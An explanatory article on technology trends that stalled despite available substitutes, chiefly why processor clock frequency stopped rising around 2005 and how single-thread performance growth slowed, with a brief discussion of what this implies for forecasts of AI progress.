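# Technology performance trends that stalled although substitutes were available

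## What is a stalled trend, and why do substitutes matter?

A stalled trend is a measure of technological performance that rose at a steady percentage rate for many years and then grew at a small fraction of that rate, or not at all, for a decade or more. The best-known case is the clock frequency of computer processors, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, which climbed for decades and has changed little since the early 2000s. The cruising speed of airliners also stalled.

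A common explanation of why steady performance trends last so long is that engineers improve one method until it reaches its limits, then switch to another, and the trend continues. A trend that stalled even though engineers already had another method available is a fairly direct test of this explanation, which is why stalls matter for forecasting.

### S-curves and how they stack

The performance of a single method usually follows an S-shaped curve. It improves slowly while people learn to make the method work, then fast, then slowly again as the method nears a limit. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), a paper on technology forecasting, calls these phases introduction, growth and maturity, and cites earlier work that found such curves in 56 groups of technologies. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), progress can stop when engineers have made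 many small improvements to a basic design and reached its best version, then restart when someone introduces a new design. The page also lists causes unrelated to the limits of a design, including regulation, price changes and the diversion of research effort to other things.

Whole fields, however, often show no flattening. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews a literature going back to Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip roughly every two years) and reports that each technology improves over the long run by a constant percentage each year, which differs between technologies. Performance at time t is Q(t) = Q(0)·e^(kt), where k sets the rate of improvement. This growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten.

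The claim of stacked S-curves reconciles the two observations. If each method multiplies performance by about the same factor and takes off as the previous one flattens, the successive curves cover equal heights on the logarithmic chart and together form something close to a straight line. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, calls the switch "technology jumping" and gives the standard example, from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which computing performance kept doubling from the 1920s on while the hardware changed from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

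People still have to switch to the new technology. The column describes how Andy Grove, as chairman of the chipmaker Intel, started research projects in emerging technologies so that the company would be ready when their markets arrived. Tony Seba, who studies the cost curves of energy technologies, says the switch happens when the new technology becomes cheaper than the old one. Before then, buyers have no economic reason to change. For one technology to succeed another, the new one therefore has to work and become attractive to buyers at about the time the old one's performance levels off.

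Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, give the idea a mathematical form. They treat overall performance as the product of k S-curves, evenly spaced in time:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x) is the standard S-curve (or sigmoid), and α is the gap between the midpoints of successive curves. Each factor grows like e^x well before its midpoint and stays near 1 well after it. At the start all k factors are growing, so f grows like e^(kx). Once the first curve has passed its midpoint, only k − 1 factors still grow, then k − 2, and so on until the last one flattens and f flattens too. The line on the logarithmic chart bends a little at every midpoint, and it stays straight only if a new S-curve is added each time an old one stops growing.

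### Why the claim comes up in arguments about AI

People who expect AI progress to continue use stacked S-curves to answer the argument that it will hit limits. Sceptics argue that developers will run short of training data, or of money for larger models. Optimists reply that earlier methods hit limits too, and something else took over each time. If new methods always arrive, a limit on any one of them does not stop the trend.

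*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that if making language models larger stops producing gains, there will be "a few months of confusion" while AI companies try the alternatives they already have, and then progress will resume from where it stopped. A companion essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens and objects only to the assumption that AI progress must flatten now. Ge and colleagues are less optimistic. They model recent AI progress as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning (training a model to work through a problem in steps), and conclude that exponential progress will end if breakthroughs stop.

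Both sides accept that individual methods run out, so their disagreement is about how long the next one takes. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that a new design could now get enough computing power quickly. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and ChatGPT, the first commercial success to use it. The essay attributes most of that gap to the work of scaling up, which the companies have since done. It may well be right about computing power, but someone still has to find a design that works, and the general observation that new methods arrive doesn't show how long that search will take.

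### What a late generation does to a trend

Suppose each generation of a technology multiplies performance by ten over ten years. That is growth of about 26% a year, since 10^(1/10) is about 1.26. Two generations in succession give a hundredfold gain in twenty years at the same annual rate. Suppose the third generation then arrives ten years late.

| Year | Performance, every generation on time | Performance, third generation ten years late |
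|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The late series plateaus from year 20 to year 30. It still grows a thousandfold over the whole 40 years, an average of 19% a year, since 1,000^(1/40) is about 1.19. From the end points alone, the trend would look healthy, if a little slower than it used to be. But a company that had planned its business around year 30 would have a tenth of the performance it was counting on.

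The third generation improves at the original rate, so it stays ten years behind the original trend line. To return to that line by year 40, it would have to improve a hundredfold in its ten years, or 58% a year.

A short delay, by contrast, barely changes average growth. If the third generation comes six months late, average growth up to the end of that generation is 25.4% a year instead of 25.9%. In effect, the strong claim about AI is that its delays will be short like this one. Three months into a delay, however, the chart looks the same whether the delay will last six months or ten years.

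### Stalls, substitutes and availability

A stall is a decade or more of growth at a small fraction of the earlier rate. For example, in a series that AI Impacts took from Devendra Sahal's book *Patterns of Technological Innovation*, the average fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and was still flat when the series ended in 1970. Particle accelerators are a less clear case. Their record energy kept rising between 1930 and 2010, but AI Impacts marks twenty years from 1960 in which it rose much more slowly. AI Impacts judged its plateaus by eye, so it is unclear whether growth slowed enough to count as a stall.

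A substitute is a different method that could raise the same measure of performance after the current method stops improving. LED lamps are a substitute for filament bulbs if the measure is light per watt. White paint also brightens a room, but it isn't a substitute by that measure because it doesn't increase the lamp's light per watt.

Calling a substitute available means little without specifying the level of availability. For a new kind of car battery, the lowest level is a small cell that survives laboratory testing. The next is a prototype pack that powers a test car. The highest is a car with the new battery that anyone can order. Years may separate these levels, and many methods never leave the laboratory.

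Processors in 2004 illustrate the difference. Sutter (2004), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, an article for software developers, noted that Intel had chips running above 4 GHz (four billion cycles a second) in the lab, but they needed too much cooling equipment for an office. Chips with several processor cores were already on sale in the PowerPC and Sparc families, and Intel and AMD planned theirs for 2005. But multicore chips could substitute for a faster clock only on some measures, because, as Sutter pointed out, a program written as a single sequence of steps can use only one core.

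### Why the date of a stall depends on the measure

Some measures describe a component (one part or design choice), and others describe the service the user gets. In a car, engine speed is a component measure, and travel time to work is a service measure. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) compares clock frequency to a heart rate and advises people to evaluate computers on the work that matters to them. The two kinds of measure can differ a good deal. *45-year CPU evolution* (2018) reports that, by the end of the 1990s, a 200 MHz MIPS processor and a 400 MHz Alpha ran the same programs at about the same speed.

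Even for clock frequency, sources date the plateau anywhere from 2000 to 2007. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, in *CPU DB* (2012), collected the specifications of 790 processors from 17 manufacturers and report that frequencies have stagnated since 2000. Sutter plotted only Intel's chips and saw the curve bend at the beginning of 2003. Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) gives around 2005. The latest dates refer more to the end of Dennard scaling, which caused the plateau, than to the plateau itself. Dennard scaling is the rule that shrinking a transistor and its voltage together keeps power per unit of chip area constant. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) puts its breakdown around 2006, and other accounts put it at 2005 to 2007.

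These dates could all be right. Danowitz and colleagues attribute part of the spread to designers moving to chips that do more work in each cycle, which kept the clock rate flat for a time while the underlying circuits continued to get faster. The date given for the stall depends partly on which of these is measured.

Processor clock speeds stalled while other measures kept improving. Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling* compares a Pentium 4 from 2004 with a later desktop chip whose clock peaks at 4.4 GHz, only marginally faster. The later chip has about 1.4 billion transistors compared with 125 million, an elevenfold increase. It also has substantially more computing capability and a lower power rating, 88 watts, down from 115.

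The speed of a single program falls in between. According to the National Research Council, it improved by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and then entered an era of "modest improvement". Danowitz and colleagues found that it was still rising with each new chip design, but they caution that part of the gain came from better compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions. Scores on one benchmark program rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware.

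This gives both sides of the argument too much freedom in choosing what to measure. A believer in stacked S-curves can defend the claim against almost any stall by switching to a measure that kept rising, and a sceptic can find a stall almost anywhere by choosing a narrow enough component. Switching measures can be reasonable, since people don't buy computers for their clock cycles, but the believer's case is much more convincing if they name the measure before the trend slows.

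Clock frequency and airliner cruise speed nearly stopped increasing. Growth in the speed of a single program and the recording density of hard disks only slowed, but for long enough to upset plans that had assumed the old rate. Other measures in the same industries kept improving during the same years. What separated the trends that slowed or stalled from those that continued, and which does progress in AI resemble?

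## Why did processor clock frequency stop rising around 2005?

Clock frequency stopped rising because chips had become too hot. Some of a chip's transistors switch at every tick of the clock, and each switch uses a little energy, which turns into heat. For decades, smaller transistors needed so much less energy per switch that engineers could pack in more of them and run them faster without a serious heat problem. By the early 2000s, the energy per switch was falling too slowly for that. The National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011) names power as the principal reason for the stall. Its charts show chip power rising exponentially for years and then levelling off, as clock frequency did.

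### Dennard scaling, step by step

A processor consists of logic gates, small circuits of a few transistors each. To send a 1, a gate charges a wire up to the supply voltage, and to send a 0 it drains the wire again. The energy this takes is proportional to the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and to the square of the voltage. Multiplying by the number of switches per second gives the power:

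power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) goes through the steps for a factor of 1.4, the typical shrink between chip generations.

When gate dimensions shrink by a factor of 1.4, about twice as many gates fit on each square millimetre, since 1.4² is about 2. The wires between them get shorter, which lowers the capacitance per gate. The time a gate needs to switch is the charge it has to move (capacitance × voltage) divided by the current. Capacitance, voltage and current each fall by a factor of 1.4, so the switching time does too, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The square of the voltage halves.

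| Change per generation | Voltage shrinks with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per square millimetre | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per gate | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Power per square millimetre | × 1 | × 2 |

Under Dennard scaling, each generation fit twice as many gates into a square millimetre of chip and ran them 1.4 times as fast without giving off more heat. If the voltage stays fixed, power density doubles every generation and is eight times as high after three. If the clock frequency stays fixed too, power density still rises by 40% per generation, because there are twice as many gates, each with 0.7 times the capacitance, assuming they all keep switching as often.

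Chipmakers never followed the rule exactly. They kept the supply at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Danowitz and colleagues attribute this to the popular logic chips of the day, which ran at 5 volts, and to processor power not yet being a problem. When voltages did start to fall, they fell only with about the square root of transistor size. In the table, that means voltage squared shrinks by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2, and power density rises by 40%. In exchange, designers got faster gates and chips that better tolerated electrical noise and manufacturing variation.

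Processor heat had been increasing for about two decades before clock frequency stalled. Early processors ran cool enough that designers could ignore heat. After the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s, voltage scaling seems to have slowed further, when processors could tolerate little more heat.

### Why the voltage stuck near 1 volt

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage raises or lowers an energy barrier. When the switch is off, the barrier holds back most electrons. But electrons at room temperature have a spread of energies, and the few with the most energy get over the barrier. This leakage current flows whether or not the transistor is doing anything useful.

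The number of electrons energetic enough to escape falls exponentially with the height of the barrier. Solomon (2010), in *Device Proposals beyond Silicon CMOS*, gives the voltage V needed to make the "on" current r times as large as the "off" current:

V = (kT/e) · ln r

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and e is the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/e is about 26 millivolts, and ln 10 is about 2.3, so every tenfold change in current takes about 60 millivolts. A transistor that leaks a millionth of its "on" current needs at least 360 millivolts to switch on. The size of the transistor doesn't appear in the formula, so making transistors smaller doesn't lower this voltage.

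A real chip needs more than this minimum voltage to drive a strong current through the switch when it is on. If a designer lowers the supply voltage but leaves the barrier alone, the current weakens and the gates slow down. Lowering the barrier as well keeps the gates fast, but leakage increases tenfold for every 60 millivolts the barrier drops.

Suppose a chip runs at 1 volt and uses 100 watts for switching. Danowitz and colleagues take leakage power in a well-optimised design to be around 30% of switching power, so this chip leaks another 30 watts. Lowering both the supply voltage and the transistors' threshold voltage by 60 millivolts would cut switching power to about 88 watts but raise leakage to about 280, so the total would rise from 130 watts to about 370.

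Rodwell (2017), in *Making better transistors*, describes another source of leakage that worsens as transistors shrink. The insulating layer between the controlling electrode and the rest of the transistor is now so thin that electrons tunnel through it, so engineers can't make it much thinner. Without a thinner layer, transistors get harder to turn off as they get shorter.

By 2010, supply voltages had been stuck at about 1 volt for some time. According to *Physics Today*, Thomas Theis and Paul Solomon argued that year in *Science* that the only decisive solution was to change the physics of how a transistor works so that it could run at a lower voltage.

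### How designers got the clock ahead of the transistors

Faster transistors account for only part of the rise in clock frequency. Danowitz and colleagues estimated how fast processors would have run if clock frequency had risen only as fast as gate speed. They measured gate speed by the delay of an inverter, a gate that turns a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, when it drives four copies of itself. Their estimate for 2012 was only around 500 MHz, less than a seventh of the frequency Intel's fastest Pentium 4 had reached in 2004.

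Most of the rest of the increase in clock frequency came from pipelining. A pipelined processor splits the handling of each instruction into stages and moves the instruction forward one stage at every clock tick. Each tick has to be long enough for the slowest stage to finish. If an instruction passes through 300 gates and the designer splits them evenly into two stages, each tick has to last 150 gate delays. With 30 stages, it has to last only 10, so the clock can run 15 times as fast on the same transistors. (This ignores the circuits that hold results between stages, which add some delay and use some energy.) Intel's 80386, released in 1985, had two stages, while the Prescott version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Designers also found faster designs for the circuits within each stage, such as adders.

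Danowitz and colleagues report what this did to power. From the 386 to a Pentium 4, transistor dimensions shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and frequency rose about 200-fold. The gates on a given area therefore increased by 16², while the capacitance of each fell by 16, so power density should have gone up by

16² × (1/16) × 200 × (1/4²) = 200.

It actually went up by a little more than 32 by 2005. Designers had made up much of the difference with methods such as clock gating, which stops the clock in idle parts of the chip. In a separate comparison with a 386 design scaled up to match the performance of later chips, the savings were about eightfold. But these savings had also stopped growing.

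Clock frequency had risen through two methods, faster gates and shorter pipeline stages. Having two methods didn't prevent a stall, because power rises in proportion to frequency whichever method is used. Once a chip couldn't shed more heat, neither method could raise the clock much further. Danowitz and colleagues note that processors with even shorter clock cycles were possible and might have been faster, but would have wasted energy. Designers instead went back to pipelines with fewer, longer stages, so the clock stayed flat for a time while gates kept getting faster.

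### The cancellations of 2004

Intel had planned to keep raising clock frequency, but in May 2004 it cancelled Tejas, the successor to Prescott. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributes the decision to the power that high-frequency chips used and the trouble Intel had making them in its new 90-nanometre process. Intel moved its engineers to dual-core chips, which it now hoped to introduce 12 to 18 months earlier than planned. A month before, Sun Microsystems had likewise dropped its UltraSparc 5 for a design with four cores.

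Nathan Brookwood, an industry analyst, asked at the time whether Intel was speeding up its multicore plans because they looked better or because the alternative looked worse. The power figures suggest it was mostly the second reason, though both could be true. Multicore chips had had limited success until then, but Brookwood pointed out that in 2004 they offered a way to use the same number of transistors at lower frequencies and voltages.

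In October, Intel also cancelled a 4 GHz version of the Pentium 4, which it had promised for the end of 2004 and then postponed to 2005. Intel kept the chip's top speed at 3.8 GHz and planned to double its on-board memory instead. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium*, published the day of the cancellation, still predicted that Intel would pass 4 GHz in 2006, a delay of about two years.

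The fastest clock on any PC processor is now 6.2 GHz, on the Core i9-14900KS, which Intel (2024) announced in March 2024. PC Gamer's *New rumour claims with '100%' confidence that AMD's next-gen Zen 6 desktop* still lists it as the record. The top clock frequency grew a little over 2% a year from 3.8 GHz in late 2004 to 6.2 GHz in 2026. It had grown roughly 30% a year from the 386 to the Pentium 4, rising 200-fold in about two decades. Had that rate continued from 3.8 GHz, processors would now run at more than 1,000 GHz.

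Even 2% is an overestimate, because it compares a 6.2 GHz peak, which the chip reaches when it is cool enough, with the Pentium 4's normal speed of 3.8 GHz. Tom's Hardware's *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed* gives leaked specifications for Intel's next desktop chips. If the leak is right, the main cores of the top model will have a base clock of 3.3 GHz, lower than the Pentium 4's, and a peak of 5.5 GHz.

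AMD's desktop chips have peaked at 5.7 GHz since 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*. Rumoured speeds for the next generation range from just over 6 GHz to more than 6.5 GHz. The upper end would be a new record but would hardly change the growth rate of clock frequency.

### Stronger cooling

If heat was the problem, better cooling was the obvious remedy. Good coolers have long been on sale, and today's peak clock speeds depend on them. Tom's Hardware's *Intel leaker claims Nova Lake desktop chips have 5.1 GHz clock limit* reports that Intel's next chips will run at no more than 5.1 GHz above 90°C. This comes from a single leaker, but if it's true, heat still limits clock speed two decades later.

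Better cooling allows only a small increase in clock speed. Running a given chip faster usually requires a higher voltage, so that its gates switch fast enough. If voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency, power rises with the cube of frequency, and a cooler that removes twice as much heat allows a clock only 26% faster (2^(1/3) is about 1.26). To sustain growth of 30% a year this way, coolers would have to remove more than twice as much heat each year as the year before.

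Hobbyists have shown roughly where the limit lies. An overclocker (someone who runs chips beyond their rated speed) got an Intel Core i9-14900KF to 9.2 GHz. PC Gamer's *Overclockers squeeze a record topping 9.2 GHz out of a 14900KF* compares this to drag racing and says it has little practical use. According to Notebookcheck, the record took liquid helium and extreme voltages, yet the clock frequency was only about 50% higher than that of the fastest chip on sale.

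Deep cooling also lowers the 60-millivolt limit, which is proportional to absolute temperature. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, a tenfold change in current takes only about 15 millivolts, so chips could run at much lower voltages. Solomon notes that engineers have long pursued this idea, but that the total energy use must include the refrigerator's. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 2.9 watts to move one watt of heat from 77 kelvin to room temperature, and real ones need considerably more.

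### Other semiconductors and other transistors

Electrons move more easily in compound semiconductors such as indium phosphide than in silicon, so these materials were a natural candidate for faster chips. Rodwell lists laboratory results for an indium phosphide frequency divider, a simple counting circuit, that ran at 204 GHz and for amplifiers that worked at 670 GHz. These circuits use bipolar transistors, which computer makers had already stopped using in processors because of the power they drew.

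Compound semiconductors lose most of their advantage over silicon in the low-power transistors that processors use. According to Rodwell, the best compound-semiconductor transistor of this kind on record in 2017 could carry only as much current at half a volt as the best comparable silicon one. It also needed more than 70 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, because the thermal limit applies to any transistor that works by raising and lowering a barrier, whatever its material. The light, mobile electrons that make these materials fast also tunnel more easily through a very short transistor when it should be off.

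Tunnel transistors would allow a lower supply voltage and much less heat. In an ordinary transistor, the most energetic electrons leak over the top of the barrier. In a tunnel transistor, electrons instead pass through a barrier from a band of energies with a sharp upper edge, above which there are no electrons to leak. The current can therefore change tenfold with less than 60 millivolts, the minimum for an ordinary transistor at room temperature.

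Tunnel transistors carry too little current. In 2010 Solomon knew of only one clear demonstration of the steep switching, in a carbon nanotube, and it worked only at currents too low for fast circuits. In 2017 Rodwell put the share of electrons that get through a typical barrier at about 3%. Since a gate's delay is the charge it has to move divided by the current, such a transistor saves energy but switches slowly. Rodwell's group and its collaborators calculated that their design with extra layers of material should let about 80% of the electrons through, increasing the current about 30-fold. Nobody had yet built a processor this way, and in 2026 no company sells one.

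Tunnel transistors are therefore a possible substitute for reducing energy per operation, but a doubtful one for raising clock frequency. The same is true of several more exotic proposals that Solomon reviewed, in which small magnets or electrically polarised cells store bits and pass them to their neighbours. These might need very little energy, but their signals typically travel about a thousand times more slowly than signals in a wire. Solomon concluded that proposals seemed less viable the further they moved from the ordinary silicon transistor. According to leaks, the next generation of desktop chips will still use silicon.

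### Superconducting logic

Superconducting logic had by far the highest clock speeds of the candidates. A superconductor carries current without resistance when it is cold enough, which for these circuits means about 4 kelvin (−269°C). The switch is a Josephson junction, two superconductors with a thin barrier between them, which can produce voltage pulses a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second) long. Each pulse corresponds to one quantum of magnetic flux, the smallest amount a superconducting loop can hold. The main version, rapid single-flux-quantum logic, represents 1s and 0s by the presence or absence of these pulses.

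The highest speed ever measured in an RSFQ device is 770 GHz, according to the SUNY Stony Brook RSFQ Laboratory. The device was a toggle flip-flop, one of the simplest useful circuits, which changes state each time a pulse arrives. The laboratory says that devices made with its older manufacturing process typically run at about 20 GHz.

Superconducting chips were also the substitute that the US National Security Agency seriously considered funding. Its *Superconducting Technology Assessment* (2005) appeared less than a year after Intel cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium. Chipmakers were turning to multiple cores, which worried the agency because some of its programs needed a few very fast processors and couldn't make good use of many slower ones. It asked a panel of experts whether superconducting chips could be ready for a supercomputer by about 2010.

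The panel said yes, if the government paid. It called for a processor of about a million gates running at 50 GHz, at a cost of $372 million to $437 million over five years. At the higher figure, the largest share, $125 million, would go to chip manufacturing. The panel saw no significant research problems left for the logic. Complex circuits had already run at 60 GHz, and a small prototype processor with seven instructions had a 16 GHz clock. That prototype was bit-serial, handling numbers one bit at a time. Adding two 32-bit numbers would take it at least 32 clock cycles, so it could do at most half a billion such additions a second.

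Cooling wasn't the main obstacle. The panel expected the refrigerators already used for superconducting magnets and particle accelerators to suffice, although engineers would have to scale some up. It also judged that the chips would use less power than silicon even counting refrigeration. This is a strong claim, because even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 watts to move one watt of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature.

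Memory was a much bigger worry, and the panel wrote that it had long been considered the technology's "Achilles heel". No existing memory was both large enough and fast enough for a 50 GHz processor, and at that speed a signal can cross less than 2 millimetres of chip in one clock cycle. The panel identified three kinds of cold memory worth developing and recommended starting on all three. Getting data out was also hard because the pulses are too weak to drive ordinary electronics directly.

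The panel concluded that without government money, "this development will not happen." It saw no commercial demand large enough to justify private investment, and the American industry was already shrinking. Northrop Grumman had suspended the most advanced superconducting chip plant the year before.

The semiconductor industry's planners came to a similar view of the market. In their 2004 roadmap, they rated superconducting logic the most mature of the possible successors to silicon, but by 2007 they had dropped it from the list. Solomon explains that working prototypes existed but the market hadn't appeared.

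Lack of money only partly explains why superconducting processors failed. The panel's timetable depended on aggressive funding, so the lack of a machine in 2010 doesn't show that its engineering judgement was wrong. But the panel consisted largely of specialists in the technology, and later work suggests they were too optimistic, at least in writing that "no radical execution paradigm shift is required". They meant that a superconducting processor could work in much the same way as a silicon one, though they did list long pipelines among the difficulties.

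In *Unconventional compute methods and future challenges for superconducting digital computing* (2025), Michelogiannakis, Butko and colleagues describe their team's attempt at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to design such a processor. The work was part of a US intelligence research programme, begun in 2017, to develop design software for superconducting chips. The 2005 panel had wanted a complete set of such software by 2010.

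In a silicon chip, a signal can pass through many gates in one clock cycle. In the usual kinds of superconducting logic, almost every gate needs its own clock pulse, because engineers can't guarantee that pulses a few picoseconds long will arrive at a gate at the same moment. Each clocked gate therefore becomes a pipeline stage. A conventional processor copied into this logic would have at least a hundred stages, whereas the deepest silicon pipelines ever built had nearly 40. Keeping such a long pipeline full of useful work is very hard.

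The team could keep the processor busier by running many independent programs through it at once, which increased the total work done. But this did not make a single program run faster, which was the main benefit the National Security Agency had hoped for from a faster clock. Michelogiannakis and colleagues concluded that this kind of processor was probably the wrong design for superconducting circuits, and they now recommend designs built around the timing of pulses.

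In 2025 the technology was still limited to laboratory chips and small prototypes. The circuits remain much less dense than silicon, on-chip memory is scarce, and heat or stray magnetic fields can create false pulses or suppress real ones. Michelogiannakis and colleagues see promising uses in controlling quantum computers and reading out very cold sensors, where the rest of the equipment needs refrigeration anyway.

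## How much did single-thread performance slow, and why did more cores not restore it?

Single-thread performance, the speed at which one processor core runs one sequential program, grew by about 50% a year until the early 2000s. Growth fell to about 20% a year after 2004 and to roughly 10% a year after 2017. Single-thread performance slowed less than clock frequency because designers had other ways to speed up a program. They also added more cores to each chip, but these speed up a program only if programmers can split it into parts that run at the same time.

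### The three factors in a program's speed

A processor runs a program as a series of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. The National Research Council names three factors that determine how fast a core runs a program: clock frequency, the average number of instructions the core completes per cycle, and the number of instructions the program needs.

performance = frequency × instructions per cycle ÷ instruction count

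Suppose a program needs 6 billion instructions. A 3 GHz core that completes two instructions per cycle completes 6 billion a second, so it runs the program in one second. If heat limits the clock to 3 GHz, the program can run faster only if the core completes more instructions per cycle or the program needs fewer instructions.

The instruction count depends partly on the compiler, which can often use fewer instructions for the same work, and partly on which instructions the processor supports. Many processors can add, say, eight pairs of numbers with a single instruction. This helps with images and sound, where a program repeats one operation on many numbers, but it does little for programs that mostly test conditions and branch.

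Instructions per cycle had more room to grow. In test scores from Preshing on Programming's *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), a 1.87 GHz Core 2 Duo from July 2006 was 41% faster than a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 from February 2004, so it did about 2.4 times as much work per cycle. By June 2011, a cheap 2.9 GHz Pentium was almost four times as fast as the 2004 chip. Better compilers account for some of these gains.

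### Running instructions at the same time

A core can run two instructions at the same time if neither uses the other's result. It can compute a = b + c and d = e + f together, but g = a + d has to wait for both. Instruction-level parallelism is the amount of such independent work available at any point in a program. Modern cores find this work by looking ahead in the program, and they run instructions out of order, as soon as their inputs are ready.

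Branches make it hard for a core to look far ahead in a program. A branch is an instruction that determines which instruction comes next, and often its result isn't available yet when the core needs it. The core predicts the result and continues, and if the prediction was wrong, it discards the work it did after the branch.

A core with a 15-stage pipeline that starts four instructions per cycle can have 60 in progress at once. If a quarter of them are branches, the core has to predict 15 branches in a row. With 95% accuracy on each, it gets all 15 right only 46% of the time (0.95^15). To get all 15 right 90% of the time, it needs 99.3% accuracy on each, and few programs are predictable enough for that. Wrong predictions also waste the energy spent on the discarded instructions, which matters on a chip already near its heat limit.

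Cores therefore complete far fewer instructions than they can. The National Research Council reported in 2011 that IBM's Power 7 could complete up to six instructions per cycle, but that cores of this kind averaged only slightly more than one on many programs. Making a core wider does little good if the program rarely has that many independent instructions to run at once.

Intel and Hewlett-Packard had tried to get around this with Itanium, a processor that was already on sale when clock speeds stalled. Itanium relied on the compiler to find independent instructions in advance and bundle them, so that the hardware could be simpler. This worked well for regular numerical programs. But a compiler can't determine in advance which way most branches will go or which data will be slow to arrive, and Itanium performed poorly on ordinary programs, which are full of such branches and delays. Conventional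 processors with the older Intel instruction set, extended to 64 bits, came to dominate the market instead.

### The gap between processor and memory

A core also has to wait for data. According to the National Research Council, fetching a value from main memory took more than 100 clock cycles by 2011, and the gap was still growing. Raising the clock frequency doesn't shorten this wait. A 50-nanosecond delay is 100 cycles at 2 GHz and 200 at 4 GHz.

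Caches are small, fast memories on the processor chip that hide most of the delay by keeping copies of recently used data. The fastest cache responds in two or three cycles. If 98% of requests find their data in a three-cycle cache and the rest take 100 cycles, the average is about five cycles. If only 90% find it there, the average is nearly 13, so even a small improvement in the cache can make a program noticeably faster.

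Larger caches help less and less, however. Danowitz and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the share of requests that miss the cache falls with the square root of its size. Under this rule, a designer who doubles the clock frequency needs a cache four times as large just to prevent the core from spending a larger share of its time waiting.

Memory still seems to matter more than clock frequency among recent chips. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025), a blog post, fits a formula to 9,161 test results from 2017 to 2024. The chips' clock frequencies ranged from 1.7 to 4.7 GHz, which made a difference of only about 22% according to the formula. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, varied by about the same factor but made a twofold difference. The formula probably overstates the effect of bandwidth, because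 cores improved over the same years as memory and, without a term for the date, the estimate for bandwidth includes some of that improvement.

### What twice as many transistors buy

A core needs transistors to look ahead in the instruction stream, predict branches and cache data. Pollack's rule says that a core's performance grows roughly as the square root of its complexity, usually measured by its number of transistors or its area. Doubling the complexity should therefore give about 41% more performance.

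Danowitz and colleagues checked the rule against their processor database, adjusting for the faster transistors of later chips. They found that performance rose with core area to the power 0.46 and with transistor count to the power 0.37. By these figures, doubling a core's area makes it 38% faster, and doubling its transistor count makes it 29% faster. A core twice as fast would need about 6.5 times as many transistors.

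This trade-off was reasonable while Dennard scaling kept extra transistors from adding heat. Once that scaling ended, a designer with twice as many transistors could build one core that was 29% faster or two of the old cores, which together could do up to 100% more work for roughly the same power. Two cores were the better choice for any customer who could keep both busy.

Part of the slowdown was a business decision. Preshing on Programming notes that most of the single-thread gains after 2004 came from Intel, while AMD designed its Bulldozer chips for programs that use many cores. A company willing to spend more money and use more power on a single core could have made it somewhat faster. But Pollack's rule suggests that restoring growth of 50% a year this way would have been prohibitively expensive, because each core would have needed about three times as many transistors every year.

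### How fast single-thread performance grew

Nearly all the published growth rates come from tests developed by the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). Each SPEC suite is a set of programs, such as a compiler, a chess engine and a file compressor. A computer's score is the geometric mean of its speeds on these programs relative to a reference machine. Manufacturers run the tests themselves and submit the results. SPEC has replaced the suite several times, most recently in 2017, so building a long series requires converting old scores into new ones, using computers that ran both suites.

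*An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth* (Ekman, Warg and Nilsson, 2004) gave the earliest warning of a slowdown. It found that performance grew by more than 50% a year, as commonly believed, but only until 1996. From then until 2004, growth was 41% a year, "with signs of a continuing decline". By contrast, the National Research Council's figure, based on SPEC's 2000 suite, is over 50% a year until about 2004.

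Preshing on Programming recalculated the rates from 5,052 test results on 715 processor models and drew the trend line for mainstream chips by eye. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (Wang, Furman and colleagues, 2024) fitted a smooth curve to about 15,000 results since 1995. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fitted a separate line to each suite and so describes the average computer tested.

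The best-known figures come from John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote the standard textbook on computer architecture. Their chart uses each year's highest score on SPEC's integer tests, according to Hennessy's slides (2020). These tests involve little arithmetic with fractions and resemble everyday software.

| Source | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council | 1985 to about 2004 | over 50% |
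| Hennessy and Patterson | 1986–2003 | 52% |
| Ekman and colleagues | 1996–2004 | 41% |
| Preshing on Programming | 1996–2004 | 52% |
| Preshing on Programming | 2004–2012 | 21% |
| Hennessy and Patterson | first years after Dennard scaling | 23% |
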